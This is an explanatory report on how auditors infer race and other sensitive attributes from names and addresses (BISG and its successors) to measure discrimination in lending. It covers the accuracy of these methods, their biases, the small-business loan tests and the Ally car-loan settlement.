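# Inferring Race and Other Sensitive Attributes to Audit AI Systems

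## How race is inferred from names and addresses

An audit for discrimination compares how an automated system treats different groups of people, such as how often a lender's model approves Black and White applicants or how much an insurer's pricing model charges them. The difference between the two groups' averages is called the gap. To compute it, an auditor needs to know each person's outcome and group, but very often only the outcome is on file. Sensitive attributes are characteristics, such as race, ethnicity, sex, religion and health, on which the law restricts decisions, data collection or both, and many organisations have no record of them. Auditors who lack this data usually turn to imputation, or inference, which means filling in the missing attribute with a statistical guess. They base the guess on proxies, which are recorded facts, such as a surname or postcode, that correlate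 with the missing attribute. In the United States, auditors most often infer race, and the standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

A system that never uses race can still produce different outcomes for different racial groups. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives a deliberately extreme example, in which a lender approves everyone with a high income and refuses everyone with a low one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, while the poor neighbourhood has 30 and 70. The lender never looks at race, yet it approves 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 percentage points. A model with hundreds of inputs can produce the same kind of gap less visibly. Auditors need group labels to measure such a gap before they can judge whether it is unlawful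 or has a good business reason behind it.

In American lending, race labels are missing partly because anti-discrimination law restricts their collection. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a creditor "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with a few exceptions (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). Even if a creditor learns an applicant's race some other way, it may not consider race in any aspect of a credit transaction, according to the FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of the manual for federal bank examiners.

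For home loans, by contrast, the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to ask anyone borrowing to buy or refinance a main residence for their race, ethnicity and sex. Applicants may decline to answer, but the lender must then record the information, as far as possible, "on the basis of visual observation or surname". The official mortgage records, which researchers often use to check inferred race, therefore contain some guesses by loan officers.

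There are exceptions outside mortgages too. A lender may ask about race to test its own compliance if it tells applicants that they need not answer. Regulation B also requires some lenders to collect the race of small-business owners, though the CFPB narrowed that requirement in May 2026 and delayed compliance until January 2028 (*CFPB Finalizes Slimmed-Down Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*, The National Law Review, 2026). The general ban still applies to car loans and credit cards, so those lenders may not ask applicants their race, even though they must be able to show that they treat racial groups alike.

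### From health plans to BISG

The method came out of health research. Insurers wanted to know whether their Black, Hispanic and Asian members were getting worse care, but they mostly had no record of members' race or ethnicity. *Use of Geocoding and Surname Analysis to Estimate Race and Ethnicity* (Fiscella and Fremont, 2006) reviewed the two techniques then available. Geocoding locates a person's address and estimates their race from the racial makeup of the surrounding area. Surname analysis looks for names typical of a particular group. It identifies many Hispanic and Asian people but is poor at distinguishing Black from White Americans, who share many surnames. Geocoding is better at distinguishing these two groups, but only where neighbourhoods are segregated.

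*A New Method for Estimating Race/Ethnicity and Associated Disparities* (Elliott, Fremont and colleagues, 2008) combined surnames and addresses using Bayes' rule and tested the result on nearly two million members of a national health plan who had reported their own race. *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity* (Elliott, Morrison and colleagues, 2009) added the bureau's then-newest surname list, and that version is BISG. Political scientists later adopted it to study voting, and the CFPB adopted it for fair-lending enforcement.

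### The formula

Write *r* for a racial group, *s* for a surname and *g* for the small area in which a person lives. The auditor wants P(*r* | *s*, *g*), the probability that someone belongs to group *r* given that surname and that address. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance of meeting all three facts together is

$$P(r, s, g) = P(s) \times P(r \mid s) \times P(g \mid r, s).$$

The first factor is the same for every group, so it drops out when the groups are compared. The second is the racial makeup of people with that surname. The third is the share of, say, all Black people named Washington who live in this particular neighbourhood. This factor is difficult to obtain because the Census Bureau publishes no table of it.

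BISG gets round this with an assumption: within a racial group, surname and residence are independent. Once the auditor knows that a person is Black, the name Washington tells her nothing further about where that person lives. P(*g* | *r*, *s*) then shrinks to P(*g* | *r*), the share of the whole group living in the area, and the formula, in the notation of Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, becomes

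$$P(r \mid s, g) \propto P(r \mid s) \times P(g \mid r).$$

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The auditor calculates the product for every group, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to one.

Both factors come from public tables. For the surname, the Census Bureau counts how people with each common name described their race or ethnicity. For instance, 91% of people named Garcia in 2020 chose Hispanic, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). For the address, the auditor divides each group's census count in the area by that group's national total. The area may be a census tract, which typically has a few thousand people, or as small as a single block.

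Here is the arithmetic for an invented applicant. Of the people with her surname, 60% are White, 35% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. Her neighbourhood is home to 2 of every 100,000 White people in the country, 8 of every 100,000 Black people and 4 of every 100,000 people in other groups.

| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makeup of the surname | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Residents per 100,000 of the group nationally | 2 | 8 | 4 |
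| Product | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Product divided by the total, 4.2 | 28.6% | 66.7% | 4.8% |

On her surname alone the applicant is probably White. With the address added, she is probably Black, at two to one against everything else.

The second row is easy to misread. It is not the racial makeup of the neighbourhood. Suppose the country as a whole were 60% White, 12% Black and 28% other. The neighbourhood's residents would then be about 37% White, 29% Black and 34% other, with White people the largest group. Living there is still evidence that a person is Black, because a Black person is four times as likely as a White person to live there. What matters is how the neighbourhood departs from the national mix. (The national mix is already present in the surname figures, and using the neighbourhood's raw makeup would count it twice.)

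### Where the independence assumption fails

People live near their relatives, and relatives share surnames, which is enough to break the assumption that surname and location are independent within a racial group. A bigger problem is that the census categories are very broad. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, give the example of Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common, and nearby Manhattan, where an Asian surname is much more likely to be Chinese. The formula puts both groups in the category "Asian", so it assumes that a Korean surname is as common among Asian residents of Chinatown as among those of Fort Lee. The name Santos causes a similar problem. In some places people with the name are mostly Hispanic, and in others they are Brazilian Americans, whom the census classes as non-Hispanic White.

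Greengard and Gelman measured how much error BISG's independence assumption causes, using Florida's voter register, which lists each voter's name, address and self-reported race. They computed every table that BISG needs from the register itself, so the inputs were exactly right for that population and only the independence assumption could be wrong. BISG still underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of Florida's counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of the counties. Because these errors mostly run in the same direction, a larger sample would not cancel them out.

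They correct BISG estimates by raking, an old survey technique that scales a table of estimates up or down until its totals match totals known from elsewhere. They start with BISG estimates for every registered voter in a state, then adjust them until the number of voters with each surname in each county matches the voter register and the state's overall racial makeup matches a large government survey. In a separate test on Florida's 2020 voters, using census inputs already adjusted to fit the state's registered voters, raking cut the mean absolute error from 10% to 4%. Raking requires a register of surnames by place for the population being studied. States have one for their voters, but an auditor with a file of car-loan applicants does not have one for everyone who applies for car loans.

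### Adding the first name

First names carry information that surnames lack, particularly about Black and White Americans with the same surname. Voicu's 2018 paper *Using First Name Information to Improve Race and Ethnicity Classification* added them to the formula as one more factor. The result is BIFSG, with an F for first name:

$$P(r \mid s, f, g) \propto P(r \mid s)\, P(f \mid r)\, P(g \mid r),$$

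where P(*f* | *r*) is the share of the group's members who have first name *f*. Suppose that 6 in every 1,000 White people have the applicant's first name, 2 in every 1,000 Black people and 3 in every 1,000 others. Multiplying the earlier products by these figures gives 7.2, 5.6 and 0.6, which come to 53.7%, 41.8% and 4.5%. The likeliest group is White again. Neither surname, address nor first name settled the matter, and an auditor who had stopped one step earlier would have recorded a different race.

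BIFSG requires a stronger form of the independence assumption, that first name, surname and residence are all unrelated to one another within a racial group. This assumption fails among Asian Americans, because Korean, Indian and Vietnamese families each pair distinctive first names with distinctive surnames.

For years, the practical obstacle to using first names was the lack of a table linking them to race. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) provided one for 4,250 names, based on mortgage applications, the one part of consumer lending where race is recorded. In April 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau released *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, which covers about 53,600 first names and 156,600 surnames, each held by at least 100 people.

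Sex is much easier to infer than race because most first names belong almost entirely to men or to women, although a few, such as Quinn and Harley, are split about evenly. Auditors can also estimate age from first names, because names go in and out of fashion, and religion from names common in a particular community. The census name tables don't cover age or religion.

### Empty blocks and missing surnames

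Even where independence holds, the census tables have gaps. The first appears when an auditor uses very small areas. Smaller areas generally make the guess more accurate, because a block is more uniform than a town, but they also produce zeros. If the census counted no Hispanic residents in a block, then P(*g* | *r*) for Hispanic people is zero there. Because BISG multiplies by this term, it gives a man named Gutiérrez who lives in that block zero probability of being Hispanic. That may be wrong, because he may have moved in after the census, the census may have missed his family, or the Bureau may have altered the count slightly to protect residents' privacy.

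Imai, Olivella and Rosenman (2022), in *Addressing census data problems in race imputation*, measured how often this happens, using the 2010 census and voter files from six Southern states. Nearly a million voters, 2.8% of those who had reported their race, lived in a block where the census had found nobody of their group, so BISG necessarily gets their race wrong. This affected fewer than 1% of White voters but 20% of Asian voters, and 31% of Asian voters in South Carolina.

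Their remedy is to treat the census count as a noisy measurement rather than the truth. In the fully Bayesian version, fBISG, Imai and colleagues replace a group's count in a block with the sum of three numbers: the census count, the number of other people in the auditor's own file whom the procedure currently places in that group and block, and a constant, set at 1, that keeps the sum above zero. Each person's estimate now depends on the estimates for their neighbours, so the software has to go through the file repeatedly, redrawing one person's race at a time given everyone else's. It then estimates each person's probabilities from how often each race is drawn for them.

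Adding the constant can by itself change an estimate substantially. In an invented example, the census counted 30 White residents, 10 Black residents and nobody else on a block, and a person living there has a surname 100 times as common among Hispanic people as in any other group. Without the constant, the estimated chance that the person is Hispanic is zero. Adding 1 to the count for each of five groups gives weights of 31 for White, 11 for Black, 1 each for Asian and other, and 1 × 100 for Hispanic, which raises that chance to 69%.

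The other gap is in the surname table. The Census Bureau leaves out surnames with fewer than 100 bearers, and about 10% of the population have such a name. For these people, the usual software substitutes the racial makeup of the whole country. This cancels the surname out of the formula, so the estimate is simply the racial makeup of the neighbourhood. With an unlisted surname, the invented applicant above would be given probabilities of 37% White, 29% Black and 34% other, the same as everyone else on her street with an unlisted surname.

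Rare surnames are also spread unevenly across racial and ethnic groups, because a name that is common in an immigrant community may still have few bearers nationally. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) matched voters in North Carolina and Florida against the 2020 tables. They found no entry for 16 to 18% of Asian voters and 10 to 12% of Hispanic voters, compared with 6 to 11% of White voters.

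One solution is a longer list of names. Imai and colleagues compiled extra names from the same Southern voter files, and *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) provides the resulting dictionaries, which contain 338,000 surnames. Together with the fix for empty blocks and the use of first and middle names, the longer list raised classification accuracy by about 14% on average across five racial groups, and by as much as 26% for Asian voters.

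But no list is complete, so Dasanaike and Imai estimate the racial makeup of people with missing surnames. They use a text-embedding model, a neural network that turns each name into 1,024 numbers, with similar numbers for names that have similar spelling or linguistic roots. They then train a second, smaller network on the surnames in the census table to predict the racial makeup of the people with each name from its numbers. For a surname missing from the table, this network produces an estimate based on similar names, which replaces the national average in the BISG formula. Predictions for people with listed surnames don't change.

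Another version of the network reads the first, middle and last name as a single string, so it can use combinations of names that BIFSG ignores. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, estimates of the Hispanic share of a census tract were off by an average of 12.2 percentage points with ordinary BISG, 9.6 with the surname network and 3.0 with the full-name network. However, surname networks need only public census tables, while the full-name network was trained on data from two million voters in four Southern states who had reported their race. Dasanaike and Imai expect it to bring smaller gains outside the South.

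### From probabilities to groups

All of these methods produce a set of probabilities for each person. There are three common ways to use these to calculate the group averages required for an audit.

Under a threshold rule, the auditor assigns a person to a group only if the probability for that group is above a cut-off, and drops anyone who has no probability above it. The auditor would count the applicant with a 66.7% probability of being Black as Black at a cut-off of 50%, but would drop her at 80%. Under the highest-probability rule, the auditor keeps everyone and assigns each person to their most probable group, even if that probability is only 40%.

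The weighted estimator does without labels. The same applicant counts as 0.667 of a Black applicant, 0.286 of a White one and 0.048 of another group, and her loan decision enters all three averages in those proportions. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that person *i* belongs to the group, and *Y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, Chen and colleagues estimate the group's approval rate as

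$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_i p_i Y_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

The gap is the difference between two such rates. The choice of rule can change these rates substantially. Suppose a lender approves two applicants whose probabilities of being Black are 66.7% and 20%, and refuses a third whose probability is 90%. With a 50% cut-off, the Black approval rate is one out of two, or 50%. With an 80% cut-off, it is zero out of one, or 0%. The weighted estimate is 0.867 divided by 1.767, or 49%. A real audit would need far more than three people, but the choice can still matter in a large file because the people whom a high cut-off removes may differ systematically from those who remain.

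Researchers test the guesses by comparing them with self-reported race in populations where it is recorded, such as Southern voters, mortgage applicants or members of a health plan. Probabilities are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of being Black are Black. Auditors who use the probabilities as weights need them to be calibrated, but calibration alone doesn't make a method useful. A method that ignored names and addresses and gave every American the national racial makeup would also be perfectly calibrated.

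Recall and precision are the usual measures for labels. Recall is the share of a group's members whom the method labels correctly, and precision is the share of people given a label who belong to that group. Suppose a file includes 100 Black applicants, and the method labels 80 people "Black", 60 of them correctly. Recall is 60% and precision is 75%. A stricter cut-off generally raises precision but lowers recall. Precision also depends on who is in the file. With the same method and cut-off, a label for a small group will be wrong more often where that group is rarer, because there are more people outside the group to mislabel. A precision figure measured on voters in Georgia therefore does not apply to loan applicants in Vermont.

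## Small-business loans: how often inferred race is wrong

Testing how well inferred race works on borrowers requires loan records that also state each borrower's race, and almost none exist outside mortgage lending. One exception is the Paycheck Protection Program, through which the US government guaranteed forgivable loans to small businesses during the pandemic. The Small Business Administration later released the loan records, which list the borrower's name and postcode and, if the owner chose to give it, the owner's race. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) used them for one of the first broad comparisons of imputation methods. The only other public American files with the same information are the voter registers of six Southern states, but several of the methods had been trained on those registers, so testing on them would have overstated the methods' accuracy.

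The released file holds about 11.5 million loans, but the test uses only 267,212, or about 2%. Most owners did not state their race, and most of those who did had borrowed in a company's name, so an imputation method would have no surname to use. The sample is therefore limited to people who borrowed under their own names and chose to state their race. Willingness to answer is related to economic outcomes, so error rates could differ among owners who left the question blank.

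The postcodes are also those of the businesses, whereas BISG requires home locations. If a Black owner has a shop in a mostly White district but lives elsewhere, BISG uses the wrong neighbourhood. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez expect this to matter little, because *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) found similar results with business addresses for loans from the same programme.

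The comparison covers six methods. One uses only the surname and another only the postcode. BISG combines the two, and BIFSG adds the first name. The Zest Race Predictor, from the company Zest AI, is a machine-learning model that uses names and neighbourhood statistics. It was trained on voter registers from Florida, Georgia and North Carolina. NamePrism sorts full names into 39 nationalities and then converts these into American racial categories. Its training data included 74 million names from email and Twitter. More than 170 papers cite NamePrism.

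Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez used the highest-probability rule to label every borrower White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or other. They checked whether the labels were right for individuals, reproduced the gaps between groups, and gave the right racial make-up for the borrowers as a whole.

### Labelling individuals

The study evaluated individual labels with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The score is low if either is low. For example, a method with 75% precision and 60% recall scores 0.67.

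BIFSG had the best overall score, but the ranking of methods varied by group. The postcode alone worked better than the surname alone for Black owners, but worse for Hispanic and Asian owners.

Health researchers had already found this pattern. Surnames are a poor guide to who is Black largely because slavery left Black and White Americans with many of the same names. Greenwald and colleagues point out that about 12% of Black Americans have one of the group's ten most common surnames, which include Williams, Johnson and Smith. Jackson is the only one of the ten whose bearers are mostly Black, at 53%. Postcodes are a better guide because segregation is greatest between Black and White Americans.

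For Hispanic and Asian owners, whose surnames are more distinctive, the surname alone gave better labels than any other method, including BISG and BIFSG. Adding the postcode made the labels worse, probably because a mostly White postcode lowers the estimated probability that an owner is Hispanic or Asian, even when the surname correctly indicates it.

NamePrism came second for Hispanic owners but scored only about 0.2 for Black owners. A nationality classifier can't easily distinguish two groups of Americans who have the same English surnames.

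The newest way to guess race uses language models. Dasanaike and Imai's text-embedding models greatly improved guesses for voters with unlisted surnames, but only about one voter in eight has such a surname. Across all North Carolina voters, the full-name model reduced the average error in estimates of a census tract's Black share only from 7.9 to 7.5 percentage points, and the error for its Hispanic share from 4.5 to 4.0.

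Another option is to ask a large language model to infer race or ethnicity from a person's record, without training it for the task. Noah Dasanaike did this in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026). Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez mention that work but did not run a language model on the loans, so they report no score to compare with BIFSG's.

### Estimating gaps

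Everyone in the file received a loan, so approval rates can't be compared. The outcome is instead whether the borrower used a fintech lender (a largely automated one, such as Kabbage) rather than a conventional bank. By self-reported race, 37.5% of Black borrowers used a fintech lender, compared with 30.2% of Asian, 26.5% of Hispanic and 8.8% of White borrowers.

BIFSG, the best labeller overall, overstated the Hispanic–White gap by more than 40%, so a true gap of about 18 percentage points appeared as roughly 25. NamePrism understated the same gap by about 30%. BISG, BIFSG and Zest's model showed Hispanic owners using fintech lenders more than Asian owners, when they actually used them less. BIFSG also wrongly ranked Hispanic owners above Black owners.

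No method won everywhere. The table shows which of the six came first on each test.

| Group | Labelling individuals | Gap with White borrowers | Share of all borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | BIFSG | – | Zest |
| Black | BIFSG | Zest | BIFSG |
| Hispanic | Surname only | Postcode only | Surname only |
| Asian | Surname only | BIFSG | BISG |

(It leaves out BIRDiE, a technique that corrects gaps without labelling anyone, which came closest of all on the Black–White gap but did worse on gaps involving Asian owners.)

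NamePrism was the worst method at recognising Black owners, yet it came closest to the true Black–Hispanic and Black–Asian gaps. This can happen because a gap is the difference between two averages, and the errors in those averages can cancel. If a method put the fintech rate at 27.5% for Black borrowers and 16.5% for Hispanic borrowers, both figures would be ten points too low, but the gap between them would be exactly right. An auditor who doesn't know the true rates can't tell whether a method is accurate or its errors happened to cancel, so these two results are a poor reason to use NamePrism. They do show that a high F1 score, which researchers often use to choose a method, is weak evidence that the method will measure a gap correctly.

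A reversed gap is a serious failure because an auditor could conclude that a lender favours the group it treats worse. *Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) used data from Uber users who had stated their own demographic details and agreed to share them for research. According to Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, the paper found that imputed race reliably got the direction of a disparity right.

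The size of the gaps helps reconcile the two results. The reversals that Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez report are all between two minority groups, whose true fintech rates differ by 4 points in one case and 11 in the other. The gaps between White borrowers and the three minority groups are much wider, at 18 to 29 points. Fair-lending examiners usually start by comparing a minority group with the majority, and if they find a gap that wide, they can probably trust its direction. But the Uber result is less reassuring for loan approvals, where gaps may be only a point or two.

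### Why the count comes out too White

All six methods overestimated the share of borrowers who were White and underestimated the share who were Black. Of the borrowers, 56% reported being White and 24% reported being Black, while NamePrism estimated 83% and 3%. BIFSG and Zest's model were the most accurate overall, though both underestimated the Black share by a few percentage points.

Some of the undercount of Black borrowers probably comes from inaccurate probabilities. About 12% of Americans are Black, half the share among these borrowers, so a method that relies on national name tables will tend to underestimate the probability that a Black borrower is Black. But assigning each borrower the most probable race produces an undercount even when the probabilities are perfect.

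Suppose a file has 1,000 borrowers, all of them Black or White, and the probabilities are calibrated. For 200 borrowers the chance of being Black is 80%, and for the other 800 it is 30%. The file then contains 160 + 240 = 400 Black borrowers. The rule labels the 200 "Black" and the 800 "White", so its count of Black borrowers is half the true number. It wrongly labels 40 White borrowers "Black" and 240 Black borrowers "White". These errors don't cancel out because most of the uncertain cases are labeled "White". Adding up the probabilities instead of the labels gives the correct total of 400.

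*Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a commercial file of 262 million American voters. The vendor, TargetSmart, gives each voter a set of probabilities and a single label, which it generally assigns by the highest-probability rule. In North Carolina, where voters can state their race when they register, using the rule produced a count of Black voters 28.2% lower than the number who had described themselves as Black, a shortfall of more than 400,000 people. Probabilities that were too low accounted for 16.3 percentage points of the shortfall, and the rule accounted for the other 11.9.

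The rule's effect is clearer among the state's Asian voters. Adding up the probabilities overcounted them by 10.8%, but labelling voters with the rule undercounted them by 20.1%.

The rule overcounts whichever group is largest among the people it cannot distinguish, and in most of the United States that group is White. Compared with the vendor's probabilities, the labels undercounted voters of colour in 48 of the 50 states. The rule overcounted Asian voters in Hawaii, where they are the largest group, and Black voters in Washington, DC.

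A stricter cut-off does not help either. Raising it to 80% increased accuracy among the labelled voters from 84% to 93%, but it left 32% of voters unlabelled and made the remaining sample even more disproportionately White.

To fix this, Dong and colleagues choose all the labels together, so that the number of people in each group matches the sum of the probabilities for that group. In the example above, the auditor would have to label 400 people "Black", including 200 of those with only a 30% chance of being Black. This would mislabel many people in so crude an example, but in North Carolina accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 84.1%, while the sum of the errors in the groups' shares fell from 15 to 7.4 percentage points. The remaining error came from the probabilities, and no way of assigning labels would have removed it without outside information. When a task doesn't require a label for each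 person, Dong and colleagues recommend using the probabilities directly.

### Who gets the wrong label

Errors in inferred race do more harm when they affect some groups more than others. Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, checked for this pattern in the 2018 voter registers of Florida and North Carolina, using a version of BISG that also used party membership. The method mislabelled about 15% of voters in each state. In Florida, it mislabelled 7% of White voters, 15% of Hispanic voters, 34% of Black voters and 48% of Asian voters. The overall error rate there is low mostly because about two thirds of the state's voters are White.

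BISG mislabelled Black voters more often in richer neighbourhoods. It mislabelled about half of them in census tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly all of them in the richest tracts. The opposite was true for White voters, whose error rate was highest in the poorest tracts. For Asian voters, the error rate stayed at around 50% whatever the income.

When a surname is common among both Black and White people, such as Brown or Johnson, BISG relies on the neighbourhood to distinguish between them. It therefore tends to mislabel people whose race differs from that of most of their neighbours, as is usually the case for Black families in rich areas. Women from minority groups are also harder to classify than men, because they are more likely to have taken a spouse's surname.

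This can badly distort a result. In North Carolina in 2016, turnout by self-reported race was 62.9% among White citizens and 58.6% among Black citizens, a gap of about 4 points. With BISG labels, Argyle and Barber got 69.1% and 38.7%, a gap of about 30 points. Turnout is especially sensitive to labelling errors, though, because the number of people who voted came from the labels while the number eligible to vote came from census estimates. Every Black voter whom BISG labelled White therefore lowered Black turnout and raised White turnout. An approval rate uses inferred race for both the approvals and the applications, so some of the error cancels out.

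To reduce the errors, Argyle and Barber fed the BISG probabilities into a second model, along with each voter's age, sex and party and neighbourhood characteristics such as income. They trained it on Florida voters, with extra weight on the smaller groups. In North Carolina, the share of Black voters with the wrong label fell from 34% to 27%, and estimated Black turnout rose to 55.5%, close to the actual figure. The error rate among White voters rose from 7% to 8%.

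Dasanaike and Imai suspect that the link with income comes largely from unlisted surnames, because it weakened considerably once their models supplied estimates for those names. But they showed this only for voters with such surnames. Black Americans are misclassified mostly when they have common surnames, such as Brown and Johnson, which are already on every list, so better coverage of rare surnames is unlikely to be enough for them.

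Greenwald and colleagues studied how such errors affect a fair-lending check. They used loan applications made from 2017 to 2019 through Lendio, an online marketplace that passes small firms' applications to several lenders. Lendio's data did not include race, so the researchers looked for the applicants' photographs on LinkedIn. A face-recognition model classified the people pictured as Black or non-Black, and the researchers then reviewed all the photographs by hand.

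They first tested the photographs on Paycheck Protection Program borrowers who had stated their race. The correlation with self-reported race was 0.87 for the photographs and 0.52 for BISG, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. BISG made more than twice as many errors as it made correct identifications of Black borrowers. (Greenwald and colleagues drew each BISG label at random, so that someone with a 20% chance of being Black got that label one time in five. This avoids the bias of the highest-probability rule but adds errors of its own, which makes BISG look somewhat worse at labelling individuals than it needs to.)

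In the Lendio data, when race was inferred from photographs, lenders approved 8.5% of applications from non-Black owners and 6.2% from Black owners, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. With BISG, the gap was only 1.3 points, so a regulator who relied on BISG would have missed 43% of it. The photographs covered only about 11,000 of the 161,000 firms, and owners with a findable LinkedIn profile may not be typical. But a photograph may show better than self-reported race how a loan officer perceives an applicant, which matters if the lender discriminates by appearance.

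Greenwald and colleagues also worked out what happens when lenders know that the regulator uses BISG. A lender can then narrow the measured gap by approving more people whose names and addresses suggest that they are Black, whether or not they are. In a simulation matched to the Lendio figures, the true gap without regulation was 4.4 percentage points. When the regulator required equal approval rates by BISG, the measured rate was 8.1% for both groups, but the true rates were 8.2% for non-Black applicants and 7.2% for Black applicants. About a quarter of the true gap remained, and the regulator could not detect it. The Black applicants who lost out were those whom BISG labels non-Black, because approving them did not narrow the measured gap.

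The Lendio results fit this account but don't prove that lenders were gaming the measure. Even without regulation, BISG would have shown a gap of 3.6 points in the simulation instead of 4.4, because some labels were wrong.

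## Car loans: how wrong labels change the measured gap

In December 2013, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department reached what was then the federal government's largest car-loan discrimination settlement. They alleged that Ally Financial, one of the country's biggest car lenders, had charged Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers more than similar White borrowers. The loan records did not include borrowers' race, so the agencies inferred it. According to the CFPB's announcement, Ally had to pay $80 million to borrowers and an $18 million penalty. Ally settled without admitting or denying the findings, though it denied the allegations in a statement quoted in American Banker's *CFPB, DOJ Using Force to Change Auto Lending Industry*.

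Ally bought its loans from more than 12,000 car dealers. The dealer sent a customer's credit application to Ally, whose pricing model set a minimum interest rate, the "buy rate", based on the risk of default. The dealer could then add up to 2.5 percentage points, or 2 points on longer loans, and Ally paid the dealer out of the extra interest. The agencies objected to this mark-up, not the buy rate.

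The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013) outlines the calculation. For more than 800,000 loans that Ally had bought in the year to March 2012, the agencies subtracted the buy rate, which reflected credit risk, from the rate the customer paid, leaving only the mark-up. They then used BISG to give each borrower a probability of belonging to each group, and entered the probabilities "directly" into a statistical model of the mark-ups. With only two groups, such a model amounts to plotting each borrower's mark-up against the probability of being Black, fitting a straight line, and taking the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%.

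By this method, Black borrowers paid 0.29 percentage points more in mark-up than similar White borrowers, Asian borrowers 0.22 points more and Hispanic borrowers 0.20 points more. Over the life of a loan, that came to more than $300 for the average Black borrower and more than $200 for the average Asian or Hispanic borrower. Ally suggested other factors that might explain the differences, but the agencies rejected them because Ally had not shown that those factors reflected legitimate business needs.

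### Deciding whom to pay

The agencies could estimate a gap without deciding any individual's race, but they could not send out cheques without doing so. Under the order, they drew up a list of eligible loans, Ally supplied the borrowers' names and addresses, and an independent administrator confirmed the borrowers' identities and eligibility. The order sets no minimum probability for including a loan on the list.

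The administrator wrote to the listed borrowers in the summer of 2015. Borrowers had until 24 October to return any required forms, and people who had received no letter could submit a claim, according to the CFPB's *Ally settlement administrator will contact eligible borrowers soon*. A loan qualified if Ally had overcharged on it and at least one borrower was Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander. About 301,000 people with 235,000 loans received money, according to the CFPB's *Harmed Ally borrowers have been sent $80 million in damages*. The average was about $340 a loan. Ally paid another $38.9 million or so for loans made in 2014.

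The order fixed the total at $80 million regardless of how many people qualified, so paying a White borrower by mistake left less for other borrowers but cost Ally nothing extra. The amount Ally owed depended on the size of the estimated gap and the estimated number of minority borrowers, so the main dispute was over these two figures.

Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee objected to the payments too. Goodwin's *House Republicans Level Another Blow at CFPB’s Auto-Lending Policies* (2016) describes a committee report on how the money was distributed. The committee's chairman, Jeb Hensarling, wanted the payments suspended until someone verified that the recipients were eligible.

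### The CFPB's defence

In September 2014 the CFPB published its method and computer code, along with a test on mortgage applications, which record race. The test, described in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), started with about 217,000 applications from 2011 and 2012. It dropped the 12% with unlisted surnames or unusable addresses, then compared BISG's estimates with the recorded race of the remaining 190,435 applicants.

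| | Share by recorded race | Share by BISG probabilities | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 82.9% | 79.7% | 0.77 |
| Black | 6.2% | 7.5% | 0.70 |
| Hispanic | 5.8% | 6.1% | 0.81 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 4.5% | 5.0% | 0.83 |

BISG also ranked people well. When one Black and one non-Black applicant were chosen at random, it gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time. The figure was 87% using surnames alone and 90% using addresses alone. All three methods performed poorly for Native American and multiracial applicants.

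The paper also defends using probabilities instead of labels. With an 80% cut-off, the CFPB would have counted 8,314 Hispanic applicants when there were 11,073, and 13% of those it counted would not have been Hispanic. It would have correctly identified only 39% of the Black applicants. The CFPB expected that cut-offs would usually undercount minority groups and might shrink the measured gaps between them and White borrowers.

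This is good evidence that BISG was better than the older methods, such as the Federal Reserve's use of a list of Spanish surnames to identify Hispanic car borrowers. But the test covers only labels and totals, not gaps like the one Ally had paid over. A method can rank people correctly 95% of the time and still give a gap of the wrong size.

### The industry's test

Baines and Courchane (2014) measured the gap itself in *Fair Lending*, a study commissioned by the American Financial Services Association, a trade group for lenders. They used a different set of mortgages and compared interest rates across groups, first by the borrowers' stated race and then by BISG probabilities, which they entered into a regression the same way the CFPB did.

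| Difference from White borrowers, in percentage points | By stated race | By BISG |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.141 | +0.264 |
| Hispanic | +0.190 | +0.297 |
| Asian | −0.052 | −0.073 |

The gaps estimated with BISG were in the right direction for all three groups but too large, by 87% for Black borrowers and by more than half for Hispanic borrowers. Adding up the probabilities also overestimated the number of Black applicants by 41%. The CFPB estimated damages by multiplying the gap by the estimated number of minority borrowers, so the two errors multiply. If both errors had been as large at Ally as they were here, the estimated damages for Black borrowers would have been about 2.6 times the correct amount.

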